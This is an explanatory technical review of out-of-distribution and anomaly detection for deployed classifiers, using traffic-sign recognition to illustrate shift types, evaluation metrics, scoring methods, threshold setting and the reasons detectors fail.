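# Reliability of out-of-distribution and anomaly detection in deployed machine learning systems

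## What it means for a deployed model to meet unfamiliar data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying, while a machine learning model is in use, inputs that come from a different source than its training data. Anomaly detection, an older, related task, is the search for inputs or behaviour that are rare compared with a record of what is normal. Both matter because an ordinary classifier returns an answer for every input, sometimes with high confidence, even when the input resembles nothing in the training data. A detector has to catch such inputs early enough for a person to step in or for the system to fall back to an action such as slowing or stopping.

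A camera system that reads traffic signs for cars sold in Europe might be trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a common training set that *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) describes as roughly 40,000 images in 43 classes. The model outputs 43 probabilities that add up to one, and the system reports the class with the highest. If the camera captures a Chinese sign with no European counterpart, a rare European sign with only a handful of training images, or an ordinary stop sign in thick fog, the system still reports one of the 43 classes, because the model has no output for "something else".

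In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) built a sign reader for Indian roads with 41 classes and tested it on continuous footage instead of selected stills. It named 75.33% of signs correctly in dense night-time traffic and 68.64% in rain, but only 37.05% on a video of unfamiliar signs. Rain may have had little effect because the training images already included bad weather. The system still found the unfamiliar signs fairly well but named them poorly, mainly by giving wrong names with high confidence. However, each condition was tested on a single video, and the 37.05% combines results for known signs in odd shapes and signs that had no class, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the errors.

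### How the data can change

The training distribution is the process that produced the training images, including the roads, country, camera and weather involved and how often each sign appeared. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same process. For an input x (here an image) with correct label y, the joint distribution is P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y given x). P(x) is how likely each kind of image is, and P(y given x) describes which label is correct for a given image. Either P(x) or P(y given x) can change after deployment.

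In a **covariate shift**, P(x) changes but P(y given x) stays the same. For example, foggy pictures may become more common, but a stop sign in fog is still a stop sign. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review for safety engineers, lists some less obvious causes, including a worn mounting that makes a sensor vibrate, a software module that expects Celsius but receives Fahrenheit, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain.

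A model's accuracy can fall under covariate shift even though the correct labels stay the same. In *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) trained classifiers on synthetic images of German signs and tested them on the Austrian versions, which a human driver reads without trouble. Accuracy fell from 98.85% to 82.03%. Most of the loss came from a few classes, and on the worst, a sign about trucks with trailers, the models were right 1.13% of the time. The test is somewhat artificial, both because the images were synthetic and because four of the 24 classes do not exist in Germany, so the researchers assembled or borrowed pictograms for them. A redesign within one country can also reduce accuracy. Models trained on current Austrian signs dropped from 98.89% to 80.18% on a proposed Austrian redesign.

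A **semantic shift** brings inputs that belong to none of the model's classes, such as the Chinese sign. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that sorts cats from dogs and receives a picture of an airplane. However good the model is at cats and dogs, it has no correct label to give. Traffic sign models can meet many such inputs. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) merged sign collections from around the world into 454 categories, of which a 43-class model can name at most about one in ten.

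**Concept drift** is a change in P(y given x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. Suppose a sign-reading system displays the speed limit in force, and a country lowers its default limit in towns from 50 to 30 km/h. The sign at the edge of town looks the same, but "50" is now wrong. A detector that uses only the images cannot pick up this change because P(x) has not changed, so someone has to supply new correct answers. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" for both new classes and changed labelling, but below the term covers only new classes.

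The rare European sign fits none of these descriptions. It came from the training distribution, just not often. Li and colleagues make the general point that an anomaly may sit in a thinly populated part of the training distribution without any shift having taken place. That is one reason to keep OOD detection apart from its neighbours, even though they share many methods:

- OOD detection looks for inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data.
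- Anomaly detection looks for departures from a record of normal cases, often of a single kind, such as photographs of defect-free factory parts.
- Novelty detection looks for patterns that have not appeared before, such as a new species, so that a system can adapt to them.
- Open-set recognition requires one classifier both to sort inputs into its known classes and to set aside those that belong to none.

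Papers draw the lines between these categories differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reserves open-set recognition for new classes within the same domain, while *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) holds that it differs from OOD detection only in how researchers run the tests. For most classification tasks, *OpenOOD* also defines "distribution" by the labels, so an OOD input must belong to a class absent from training. By that rule the fogged stop sign is not OOD, and a detector that accepts it has made no error, though a driver might still consider that a failure. The discussion below uses the wider sense of OOD, which includes fog.

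### The world, the operating domain and the learned region

Developers of a safety-critical system write down the conditions in which they intend it to work, such as road types, weather, countries and speeds. These conditions are the operational design domain (ODD), and the developers' safety claims hold only inside it. Hodge and colleagues draw this as nested regions. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could encounter. W contains C, the ODD, and C contains M, the part of the ODD that the model has learned, which is always an approximation. M has holes, marked B, where training went wrong even though the data were available.

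The paper's example is a sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign falls outside C, while a rare sign with too few training images falls inside C but outside M. A sign that was adequately represented, but that the model failed to learn because of the settings its developers chose, falls in a hole B. If the ODD permits fog but the training images contain hardly any, foggy signs also fall inside C but outside M. Fog thicker than the ODD permits is outside C.

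An input within the conditions the manufacturer promised to handle can still be unfamiliar to the model, or it can be familiar and misjudged. Hodge and colleagues count the holes B as OOD with respect to the model, but under the definitions used above, an input there is ID and the model is wrong about it. More data may close the gap between C and M, but fixing a hole requires changing the model or its training. A detector that measures resemblance to the training data cannot be expected to flag an input from a hole, because the input does resemble that data.

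A car can also leave its ODD without encountering any unfamiliar images, for example by crossing into a country that uses the same stop sign. The car could detect the crossing from a map but not from its camera. At the highest level of driving automation, where the car should cope anywhere, C equals W, so nothing is outside the ODD and the manufacturer has undertaken to handle every unfamiliar input.

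### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input a numerical score. From here on, a higher score always means a more suspicious input. The detector flags the input if the score reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise accepts it as normal. The measures of performance use only the scores, regardless of how the detector computes them. The ten scores below are invented.

| Input | Source | Score | Model's label |
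|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, clear day | ID | 0.05 | right |
| 50 km/h limit, clear day | ID | 0.11 | right |
| Give-way sign, dusk | ID | 0.22 | right |
| 80 km/h limit, read as 60 | ID | 0.30 | wrong |
| Rare sign, few training images | ID | 0.60 | wrong |
| Foreign version of a known warning sign | OOD | 0.26 | wrong |
| Stop sign in thick fog | OOD | 0.45 | right |
| Round shop logo | OOD | 0.55 | wrong |
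| Foreign sign with no European counterpart | OOD | 0.85 | wrong |
| Known sign through a mud-smeared lens | OOD | 0.92 | wrong |

With the threshold at 0.50, the detector flags three of the five OOD inputs, so its **miss rate**, the share of OOD inputs it accepts as normal, is 40%. It also flags one of the five ID inputs, the rare sign, so its **false-alarm rate** is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 reduces the miss rate to zero but doubles the false-alarm rate to 40%. No threshold removes this trade-off for any detector whose scores overlap in this way.

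To compare detectors, researchers often fix one of the two rates and report the other. **FPR@95** is the miss rate when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, which means a false alarm rate of 5%. With only five ID inputs, the threshold has to accept all five to reach 95%, which puts it just above 0.60. The detector now accepts the shop logo too, so FPR@95 is 60%.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The five OOD and five ID inputs in the table form 25 pairs, and the OOD input scores higher in 21 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Despite this respectable AUROC, a detector using the same scores misses three of the five OOD inputs at a strict false-alarm setting. A user who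 has to choose a threshold needs to know that miss rate.

FPR@95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", but papers differ on which class is positive, which can mislead readers. Yang and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. Someone who thinks of the detector as an alarm will call OOD inputs positive, so a false positive is a false alarm on an ID input. For the table, the alarm convention means setting a threshold that catches at least 95% of OOD inputs, which here means all five. The false positive rate is then 40%, compared with 60% under the other convention. Hodge and colleagues sensibly advise engineers to replace vague demands for robustness with a numerical requirement, such as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%. Unless the requirement also names the positive class, a supplier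 can meet it under either convention.

AUROC stays the same whichever class is treated as positive, as long as the direction of the score is reversed too. Kirchheim and Ortmeier's formula counts the pairs in which the OOD input scores higher, as above, but the sentence introducing it mistakenly describes the reverse. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which summarises what share of the inputs labelled positive really are positive, depends much more on which class is treated as positive. On a dataset of celebrity faces, Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested a standard baseline that relies on the classifier's own confidence. Its AUPR was 85.06% with ID as the positive class and 13.42% with OOD as the positive class. Its AUROC was 48.68%, slightly below the 50% expected from a random ranking. A random ranking has an AUPR close to the positive class's share of the test data, so the 85%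 probably reflects little more than a test set made up mostly of ID images.

In the following sections, FPR@95 means the share of OOD inputs that a detector misses when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. We use "miss" and "false alarm" instead of "positive" and "negative" where possible.

### What the user wants to know

People who install a detector usually want an answer to one of three questions, and often do not say which:

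1. Is this input unfamiliar?
2. Is the model wrong on it?
3. Is the system now unsafe?

The miss rate and false-alarm rate above measure how well the detector identifies unfamiliar inputs. The result changes if the same scores, at the same threshold of 0.50, are used to identify the model's errors. The model mislabels six of the ten inputs, and the detector flags four of those six and none of the four that the model gets right. The alarm on the rare sign, counted earlier as a false alarm, is useful here because the model mislabels that sign. Failing to flag the fogged stop sign is harmless because the model labels it correctly. The detector still misses two errors, the 80 km/h sign read as 60 and the mislabeled foreign warning sign. Researchers call the search for errors on ID data misclassification detection, and Lu and colleagues distinguish it from OOD detection because an input can be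 unfamiliar without being mislabeled, and mislabeled without being unfamiliar.

Li and colleagues point out that a model's uncertainty concerns which of the known labels to assign. It therefore does not establish whether an input is unfamiliar. A good model will be uncertain about a blurred sign that could read 60 or 80, even though such signs are familiar. A model trained only to tell trucks from cars may confidently label a dog as a truck.

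How dangerous a mistake is depends on things that appear in neither the image nor the label. Reading an 80 speed-limit sign as 60 slows the car down, while reading 60 as 80 on a wet bend could send it off the road. Maletzky and colleagues kept signs such as the ban on animal-drawn vehicles in their tests, although they don't apply to cars, because confusing one with a sign that does could still cause trouble.

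The effect of a warning also depends on what the rest of the system does with it. Mishra and colleagues built a sign reader that keeps its output from flickering by locking a name onto a sign once at least three of the last five readings agree with enough confidence. This lock is part of a smoothing step that raised accuracy by 10.58 percentage points. Once a name has locked, the system ignores later readings of "unknown" for that sign and replaces the name only if a rival has clearly higher confidence. If the early readings were wrong, the display therefore keeps showing the wrong sign even after the model correctly reads it as "unknown".

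## How detectors score a single input

Most detectors compute their scores from values that the classifier produces anyway. A typical image classifier works in three stages. Its early layers turn the picture into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. A final layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, and a higher logit means more evidence for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_C into the class probabilities:

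p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

Each stage discards some information, so it matters which stage a detector uses. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more suspicious input, so some formulas have the opposite sign from those in the original papers.

### Confidence scores

The simplest score is one minus the highest softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this **maximum softmax probability** method as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A high score means that no class received a high probability. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier has already computed the probabilities. Those probabilities can be badly misleading. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. The score still separated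 noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because detection depends only on how the inputs are ranked, and real digits usually received an even higher top probability.

The ordering gets worse when a classifier has many similar classes. A photograph of a familiar dog may split its probability among several breeds, so its top probability is low even though the image is ordinary. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2019) therefore proposed using the negative of the **maximum logit**, taken before softmax divides the evidence among the classes. On a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, this cut the average FPR@95 from 53.0% to 36.6%, but most of that gain came from computer-generated blobs. On photographs of unfamiliar scenes, the miss rate was 88% with softmax and 89% with the maximum logit.

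The **energy** score uses all the logits at once. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −T · ln(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_C/T))

where T is a scaling constant, usually 1. High energy means that the classifier found little evidence for any class. Three sets of logits show how the scores differ:

| Logits | Highest softmax probability | Highest logit | Energy |
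|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | 4 | −4.07 |
| (14, 11, 10) | 0.936 | 14 | −14.07 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 0.333 | 3 | −4.10 |

For logits (4, 1, 0), the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The top softmax probability is 54.6/58.3 = 0.936, and the energy is −ln 58.3 = −4.07. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies all three exponentials by the same factor, which cancels out in the softmax division but lowers the energy by 10, to −14.07. If familiar images usually have energies near −14, the input with logits (4, 1, 0) has an unusual energy but a normal softmax score.

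The maximum logit separates those two inputs just as well. It differs from energy on the third row, where the evidence is spread evenly. The energy scores of (3, 3, 3) and (4, 1, 0) are almost the same, but (3, 3, 3) is more suspicious by maximum logit and far more suspicious by softmax.

Liu and colleagues found a real pair similar to the first two rows. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, gave a top probability of 1.0 to one of its own test images and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They also argue that energy tracks how probable an input is under the training distribution. This theoretical argument is weaker than it sounds, and a better reason to use energy is that it often works. The usual training loss depends on the logits only through softmax, so adding 10 to every logit for an image leaves the loss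 unchanged. Training therefore does not directly fix the overall level of the logits, which is what separates the first two rows.

Recent papers mostly adjust these scores rather than replace them. Some classes get high logits on ID data whatever the image shows, so *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the energy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) combines the highest logit with several others, chosen separately for each model. Its reported FPR@95 on the large ImageNet photograph collection is 6.73% lower than with the maximum logit alone.

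### Distances between features

A second family of scores measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, do this with the **Mahalanobis distance**, which counts distance in units of the data's normal spread. Before deployment, the developer computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around their class averages and how they vary together. The score for an input with features f(x) is its squared distance to the nearest class:

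M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

A hypothetical model has two features and two classes. Class A has mean (0, 0) and class B has mean (8, 0). Within each class, the features are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

| | Input P at (3, 0) | Input Q at (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance to A | 3 | 2 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance to A | (3/2)² = 2.25 | (2/0.5)² = 16 |
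| Squared Mahalanobis distance to B | (5/2)² = 6.25 | (8/2)² + (2/0.5)² = 32 |
| Score | 2.25 | 16 |

Q is a more suspicious input than P, even though P is further from class A by ordinary distance. Members of class A often differ by 3 along the first feature but almost never by 2 along the second.

All classes share one covariance matrix, Σ, because most have too few images to estimate their own, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. Scoring an input takes only a little matrix arithmetic on features that the classifier already has.

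Lee and colleagues added two refinements that require more computation. The first changes the input slightly to lower its score, which takes a backward pass through the network and then another forward pass. In their tests, this lowered the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. The second computes a distance at every layer and takes a weighted sum. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, the plain distance missed 45.49% of OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the version with both refinements missed 3.58%.

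The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on a trained network's features and rejected it. Their **nearest-neighbour** score needs no assumption about shape:

1. Run every training image through the network once, scale each feature vector to length 1, and store it.
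2. Do the same for the new input.
3. Compute its distance to the stored vectors and report the distance to the k-th nearest.

A high score means that the k-th closest training image is far from the input. In the experiments, k was 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. Scaling matters because the raw distances from an ordinary classifier performed poorly.

Nearest-neighbor detectors need a lot of memory. For CIFAR-10, the detector stores 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers each, or 25.6 million numbers in total. The Mahalanobis score needs about a hundredth as much, for ten class averages and one 512-by-512 matrix. Search time is less of a concern because approximate search libraries take milliseconds even on very large collections.

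### Combining features and logits

Detectors based on feature distances and detectors based on logits can give different results because the final layer discards information. A network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can change without altering any logit. An image's features can therefore be far from those of every training image and still produce the same logits as a familiar image.

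Virtual-logit matching, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ViM*, adds some of the lost information back. It first finds the D directions in which the training features vary most, after shifting the features so that the final layer needs no constant term. D is 1,000 for a network with 2,048 features, a setting that *In or Out?* (2023) also follows. The part of a new input's features that lies outside those directions is the residual, r(x). The method then multiplies the residual's length by a constant α, so that on training images it is on average as large as the highest logit. This gives the logit of an imaginary extra class, "none of the above". The score is the softmax probability of that class:

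ViM(x) = exp(α‖r(x)‖) / (exp(α‖r(x)‖) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

Suppose the highest logit averages 12 on training images and the residual's length averages 3, so α = 12/3 = 4. Two inputs both have the logits (14, 11, 10), so every confidence score is the same for both. The first has a residual of length 2, which gives a virtual logit of 8 and a score of 0.002, while the second has a residual of length 5, which gives a virtual logit of 20 and a score of 0.997.

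Wang and colleagues show that ViM ranks inputs exactly as α‖r(x)‖ + E(x) does, where E(x) is the energy score at T = 1 and α‖r(x)‖ is a penalty for unusual features. ViM adds about as much computation as one more final layer. Li and colleagues tried both ViM and a plain sum of the Mahalanobis and softmax scores, and neither consistently beat the individual scores it combines.

### Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

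Another approach trains several classifiers and measures how much they disagree. A Bayesian method does something similar with a probability distribution over the weights of one model. In both cases, the detector averages the predicted probabilities and splits the total uncertainty into two parts. With H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is,

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

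The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to settle on one model.

For example, an ensemble of two classifiers might have to classify a speed-limit sign as 60 or 80. If the sign is blurred, both may answer (0.5, 0.5). The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it from ambiguity. If the sign is sharp but strange, one classifier may answer (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). The average and the total uncertainty are the same as before, but now all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. A detector that uses the disagreement term would flag only the strange sign. The main attraction of ensembles is that they can make this distinction, which a single softmax score cannot.

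An ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single model. Bayesian approximations that treat only the final layer as uncertain need much less, because the compute-heavy early layers run only once. Li and colleagues found that, with both methods, disagreement among the predictions shrinks as the training set grows.

### Density and reconstruction models

Some detectors ignore the classifier and use a density model to estimate p(x), the probability density of an input x under the training distribution. The score is −ln p(x). Normalising flows, for instance, are networks that transform images reversibly into simple random noise, which makes it possible to calculate p(x) exactly. The Mahalanobis score is a simpler related method that amounts to a Gaussian density model of the features. Deep density models of whole images have performed poorly as detectors,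 and sometimes give OOD images a higher density than ID images.

A reconstruction model learns to compress and rebuild ID inputs. The usual score is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the rebuilt version of the input x. A high score means the model could not rebuild the input from what it learned about normal data. Lu and colleagues describe newer versions that hide part of an image and fill it in, or that add noise and use a diffusion model to remove it. ViM's residual is also a reconstruction error, the one left after rebuilding the features from D directions.

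Both kinds of model need a second network at run time, and a diffusion model may need to run many times per image. Reconstruction suits settings where normal inputs look alike. Hendrycks and colleagues note that it works well on brain scans and factory products but less well on street scenes, where layout and lighting vary too much for the reconstruction error to be very informative.

### Training with outlier examples

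All the methods so far learn only from ID data. **Outlier exposure** also trains the classifier on a collection of images from outside its classes and rewards it for being unsure about them. Li and colleagues write the loss as

L = average loss on ID images + α · average cross-entropy between the predictions on outliers and the uniform distribution

The weight α sets how much the outliers count in the training loss. With three classes, an outlier that gets the probabilities (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) adds 2.40 to the loss before weighting, while one that gets a probability of one third for each class adds 1.10, the lowest possible. After training, the detector can use the ordinary softmax score, so scoring at run time stays the same.

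Liu and colleagues apply the idea to energy, with two limits, m_in and a higher one, m_out. The extra loss is

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

which penalises ID images with energy above m_in and outliers with energy below m_out. For outliers, they took a huge collection of small web images and removed those that also appear in CIFAR. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average FPR@95 over six OOD test sets was 33.01% with plain energy, 8.53% after outlier exposure, and 3.32% after training with the energy limits.

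These are large gains, but they depend on the choice of outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of energy training is equivalent to a classifier that distinguishes the ID training images from the outlier training images. The ideal energy changes linearly with the probability that an input belongs to the outlier group, from m_in when it is certainly ID to m_out when it is certainly an outlier. This optimum does not account for kinds of outliers that the developer never collected.

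Adding an explicit "other" class has the same limit. Li and colleagues trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Outlier exposure can also make the classifier worse. In one experiment, it reduced accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%. A developer who expects a lot of fog and few unknown signs might reasonably decide against outlier exposure.

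When real outliers are hard to find, developers can create synthetic ones. Lu and colleagues describe methods that sample from sparse regions of the feature space, and one that uses an image generator to replace the main object in an in-distribution picture while keeping the background.

### Scores from vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from pictures paired with captions. CLIP turns an image and a piece of text into vectors of the same kind, and the cosine similarity between the two, a number from −1 to 1, is high when the text fits the image. This allows OOD detection without training a classifier. The developer writes down the class names, and the model compares each new image with each name. The score that *In or Out?* describes under the name **maximum concept matching** applies softmax to the similarities s₁, …, s_C:

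score = 1 − max over k of exp(s_k/T) / (exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(s_C/T))

A high score means that no class name fits the image much better than the others.

With T = 1, if one of 43 sign names has a similarity of 0.30 and the other 42 have 0.20, the top probability is only 0.0256, barely above the 0.0233 of a uniform guess. This small difference does no harm, because the threshold is set on the same narrow scale. CLIP computes the text vectors once, so each input needs only one pass through its image network. That pass is extra computation if a different model classifies the signs.

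Lu and colleagues divide methods of this kind by how many labelled ID images they use: none, a few, or a full training set. They also note that large pretrained models are changing the meaning of OOD. CLIP's training data, which came from the web, may well have included Chinese traffic signs. If so, such a sign is OOD only in that its name is missing from the developer's list of classes.

### Which scores are still competitive

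*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. No detector was best in every case. SCALE, which reshapes the features before computing a score, had the best average rank at 5.15. GRAM, a 2020 method that compares feature statistics across many layers, came second at 6.54. Detectors like SCALE usually end with an energy calculation, so energy is still used as a component. Maximum softmax probability ranked lower on average, although Li and colleagues (2025) called it highly competitive.

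Krumpl and colleagues say that top-ranked methods are usually reliable on a network trained in the standard way. For networks with heavily customised training, they recommend GRAM, nearest neighbours or relative Mahalanobis, a variant that subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. Their study covers only methods added to a classifier after training, so it does not assess ensembles, generative models, outlier exposure or CLIP.

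The choice of score also depends on whether the user wants to detect unfamiliar images or the classifier's mistakes on familiar ones. GRAM detects unfamiliar images well, but it did no better than chance at separating the classifier's correct answers from its mistakes on in-distribution images, with an average AUROC of 0.50. On the same task, maximum softmax probability averaged 0.85 and nearest neighbours 0.63.

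### Setting the threshold

A detector flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold chosen by the developer. Suppose the developer sets aside 1,000 sign images not used in training, computes their scores and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. A threshold between the 950th and 951st scores accepts 950 images and flags 50, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. In general, for a false-alarm rate of *a*, the developer sets the threshold so that a fraction 1 − *a* of the held-out ID images score below it.

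The developer chooses this threshold without OOD data, because the false-alarm rate depends only on ID inputs. Setting a miss rate would require a sample of the OOD inputs that the system will encounter, which the developer doesn't have. A threshold tuned on one kind of OOD input, such as shop logos, could be quite wrong for another, such as fog.

The images should be held out because a network fits its own training images more closely than new ones. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets a nearest-neighbour threshold from the distances within the reference set itself. If the network also trained on that set, new ID inputs will probably lie further from their neighbours, and false alarms will exceed the target. Sample size also limits precision. With 1,000 images, a measured false-alarm rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate between roughly 3.6%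 and 6.4%. For a target of 0.1%, only one of the 1,000 images would lie above the threshold, which is far too few to set it reliably.

Many detectors have settings, such as k, D or the size of Lee and colleagues' nudge, that researchers commonly choose by checking performance on some OOD images. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier work, including that of Lee and colleagues, for tuning on the same OOD datasets used for the final test, which inflates the results. Their benchmark provides separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test. A buyer who hears that a detector "needs no OOD data" should ask whether that covers the settings or only the threshold.

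Even with a correctly set threshold, a detector's miss rate can vary widely with the kind of input. Sun and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on one CIFAR-10 classifier, with the threshold set at a 5% false-alarm rate. It missed 9.24% of images of house numbers and 83.50% of photographs of places.

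## Why a detector can miss unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues argue that large differences in miss rate between kinds of OOD input are to be expected. A classifier learns what separates its own classes from each other, but its training does not require it to learn what separates them from everything else. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the choice among the known labels is uncertain. Neither directly measures whether the input came from a different distribution, which is what the user wants to know. Detectors work as well as they do because inputs from a different distribution often have unusual features or an uncertain classification, but nothing in the training ensures this.

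### Features that do not separate the inputs

Li and colleagues trained a small image network, ResNet-18, on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it labelled about 95% of images correctly. When they then showed it dogs, the network's features for the dog images overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from in-distribution images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Presumably the network had learned to tell cats from vehicles by general signs such as fur, which dogs also have.

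A better scoring formula would not have helped much, because if the network produces the same features for a dog and a cat, every score computed from those features is the same for both. This includes confidence scores, since the logits depend only on the features.

To estimate how much of the error has this cause, the researchers built an "oracle". They collected features for both ID and OOD images from networks trained on ImageNet, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. Real detectors can't train on the OOD images they will face, so the oracle's AUROC estimates the best that any feature-based method could achieve. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000, even the oracle left a clear error. The estimate is not a strict bound, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot, and the network's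 earlier layers may hold information that its last features have lost.

Useless features can also obscure useful ones. Suppose a detector uses 512 uncorrelated features, and an OOD input is unusual in only one of them, by four standard deviations. That adds 16 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. For ID inputs, this squared distance averages 512 and typically varies by about 32, so an extra 16 is hardly noticeable. If the detector used only 32 features, including the unusual one, the average would be 32 and the typical variation 8, so the extra 16 would stand out.

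Choosing the right features requires knowing the OOD inputs. When Li and colleagues used both ID and OOD images to choose between 32 and 256 directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one network, the 32 directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at finding textures and unfamiliar plants and animals.

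Some poor results occur because the "OOD" test images include a class the model was trained on. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traced an AUROC of 0.326 on one benchmark to such a class. Without it, the AUROC was 0.911. The paper presents this explanation as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument. It can't explain their results with dogs, which their network had not been trained on.

### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

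A confidence score works only if the classifier is unsure about unfamiliar inputs and sure about familiar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label would be right. Classifiers are rightly less certain about these images than about other in-distribution images, so confidence scores separated them from the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

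The opposite failure, high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, is more dangerous. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped surfaces, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about ordinary in-distribution images. A smaller network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

Across 14 ImageNet models and three OOD collections, the softmax score missed an average of 66.5% of OOD inputs when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar inputs (FPR@95). The maximum logit, energy and entropy scores also missed more than 60% on average. The rate varied with the model and the test. On ImageNet-OOD, the softmax score missed 83% with ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained on 142 million images.

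The same thing happened with text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was right 96.3% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on. The confidence scores missed at least 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions. Many of those misses may be harmless, because the task and its three possible answers stay the same, so the model may well answer correctly.

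When the labels stay the same, detecting unfamiliar inputs conflicts with making a network robust to them. Developers design and train a sign reader to give the same output for a stop sign in fog as on a clear day. The better they succeed, the harder it is to detect the fog from the output.

Outlier exposure has the opposite effect. The accuracy loss of over 10% mentioned earlier came from an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with outliers and one without. They tested both on photographs of CIFAR-10 classes from two other collections and on images with 15 kinds of damage, including fog and snow. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes but made the classifier less accurate on these shifted images. It did not improve the detection of handwritten digits, perhaps because they looked so unlike the outliers used in training.

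### Why more data can make disagreement less useful

Ensembles and Bayesian methods can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because they measure how uncertain the choice of model remains given the training data. The data can leave little doubt about which model to use, even if that model has no meaningful output for an input from outside its training classes, such as a dog.

A classifier trained on 100 images of cars and trucks, with uncertain final-layer weights, might estimate the truck logit minus the car logit for a certain dog as 3, with a standard deviation of 2. About 7% of the plausible models would then classify the dog as a car, and a detector could pick up that disagreement. If the estimate stays at 3 and the standard deviation shrinks inversely with the square root of the sample size, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 with 10,000 images. Practically every plausible model would then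 classify the dog as a truck, leaving the detector almost no disagreement to pick up, even though the dog is as unfamiliar as before.

Li and colleagues used a Bayesian final layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse, and its performance approached that of an ordinary single model. They argue more generally that unlimited ID data would remove all epistemic uncertainty, but OOD inputs would still exist.

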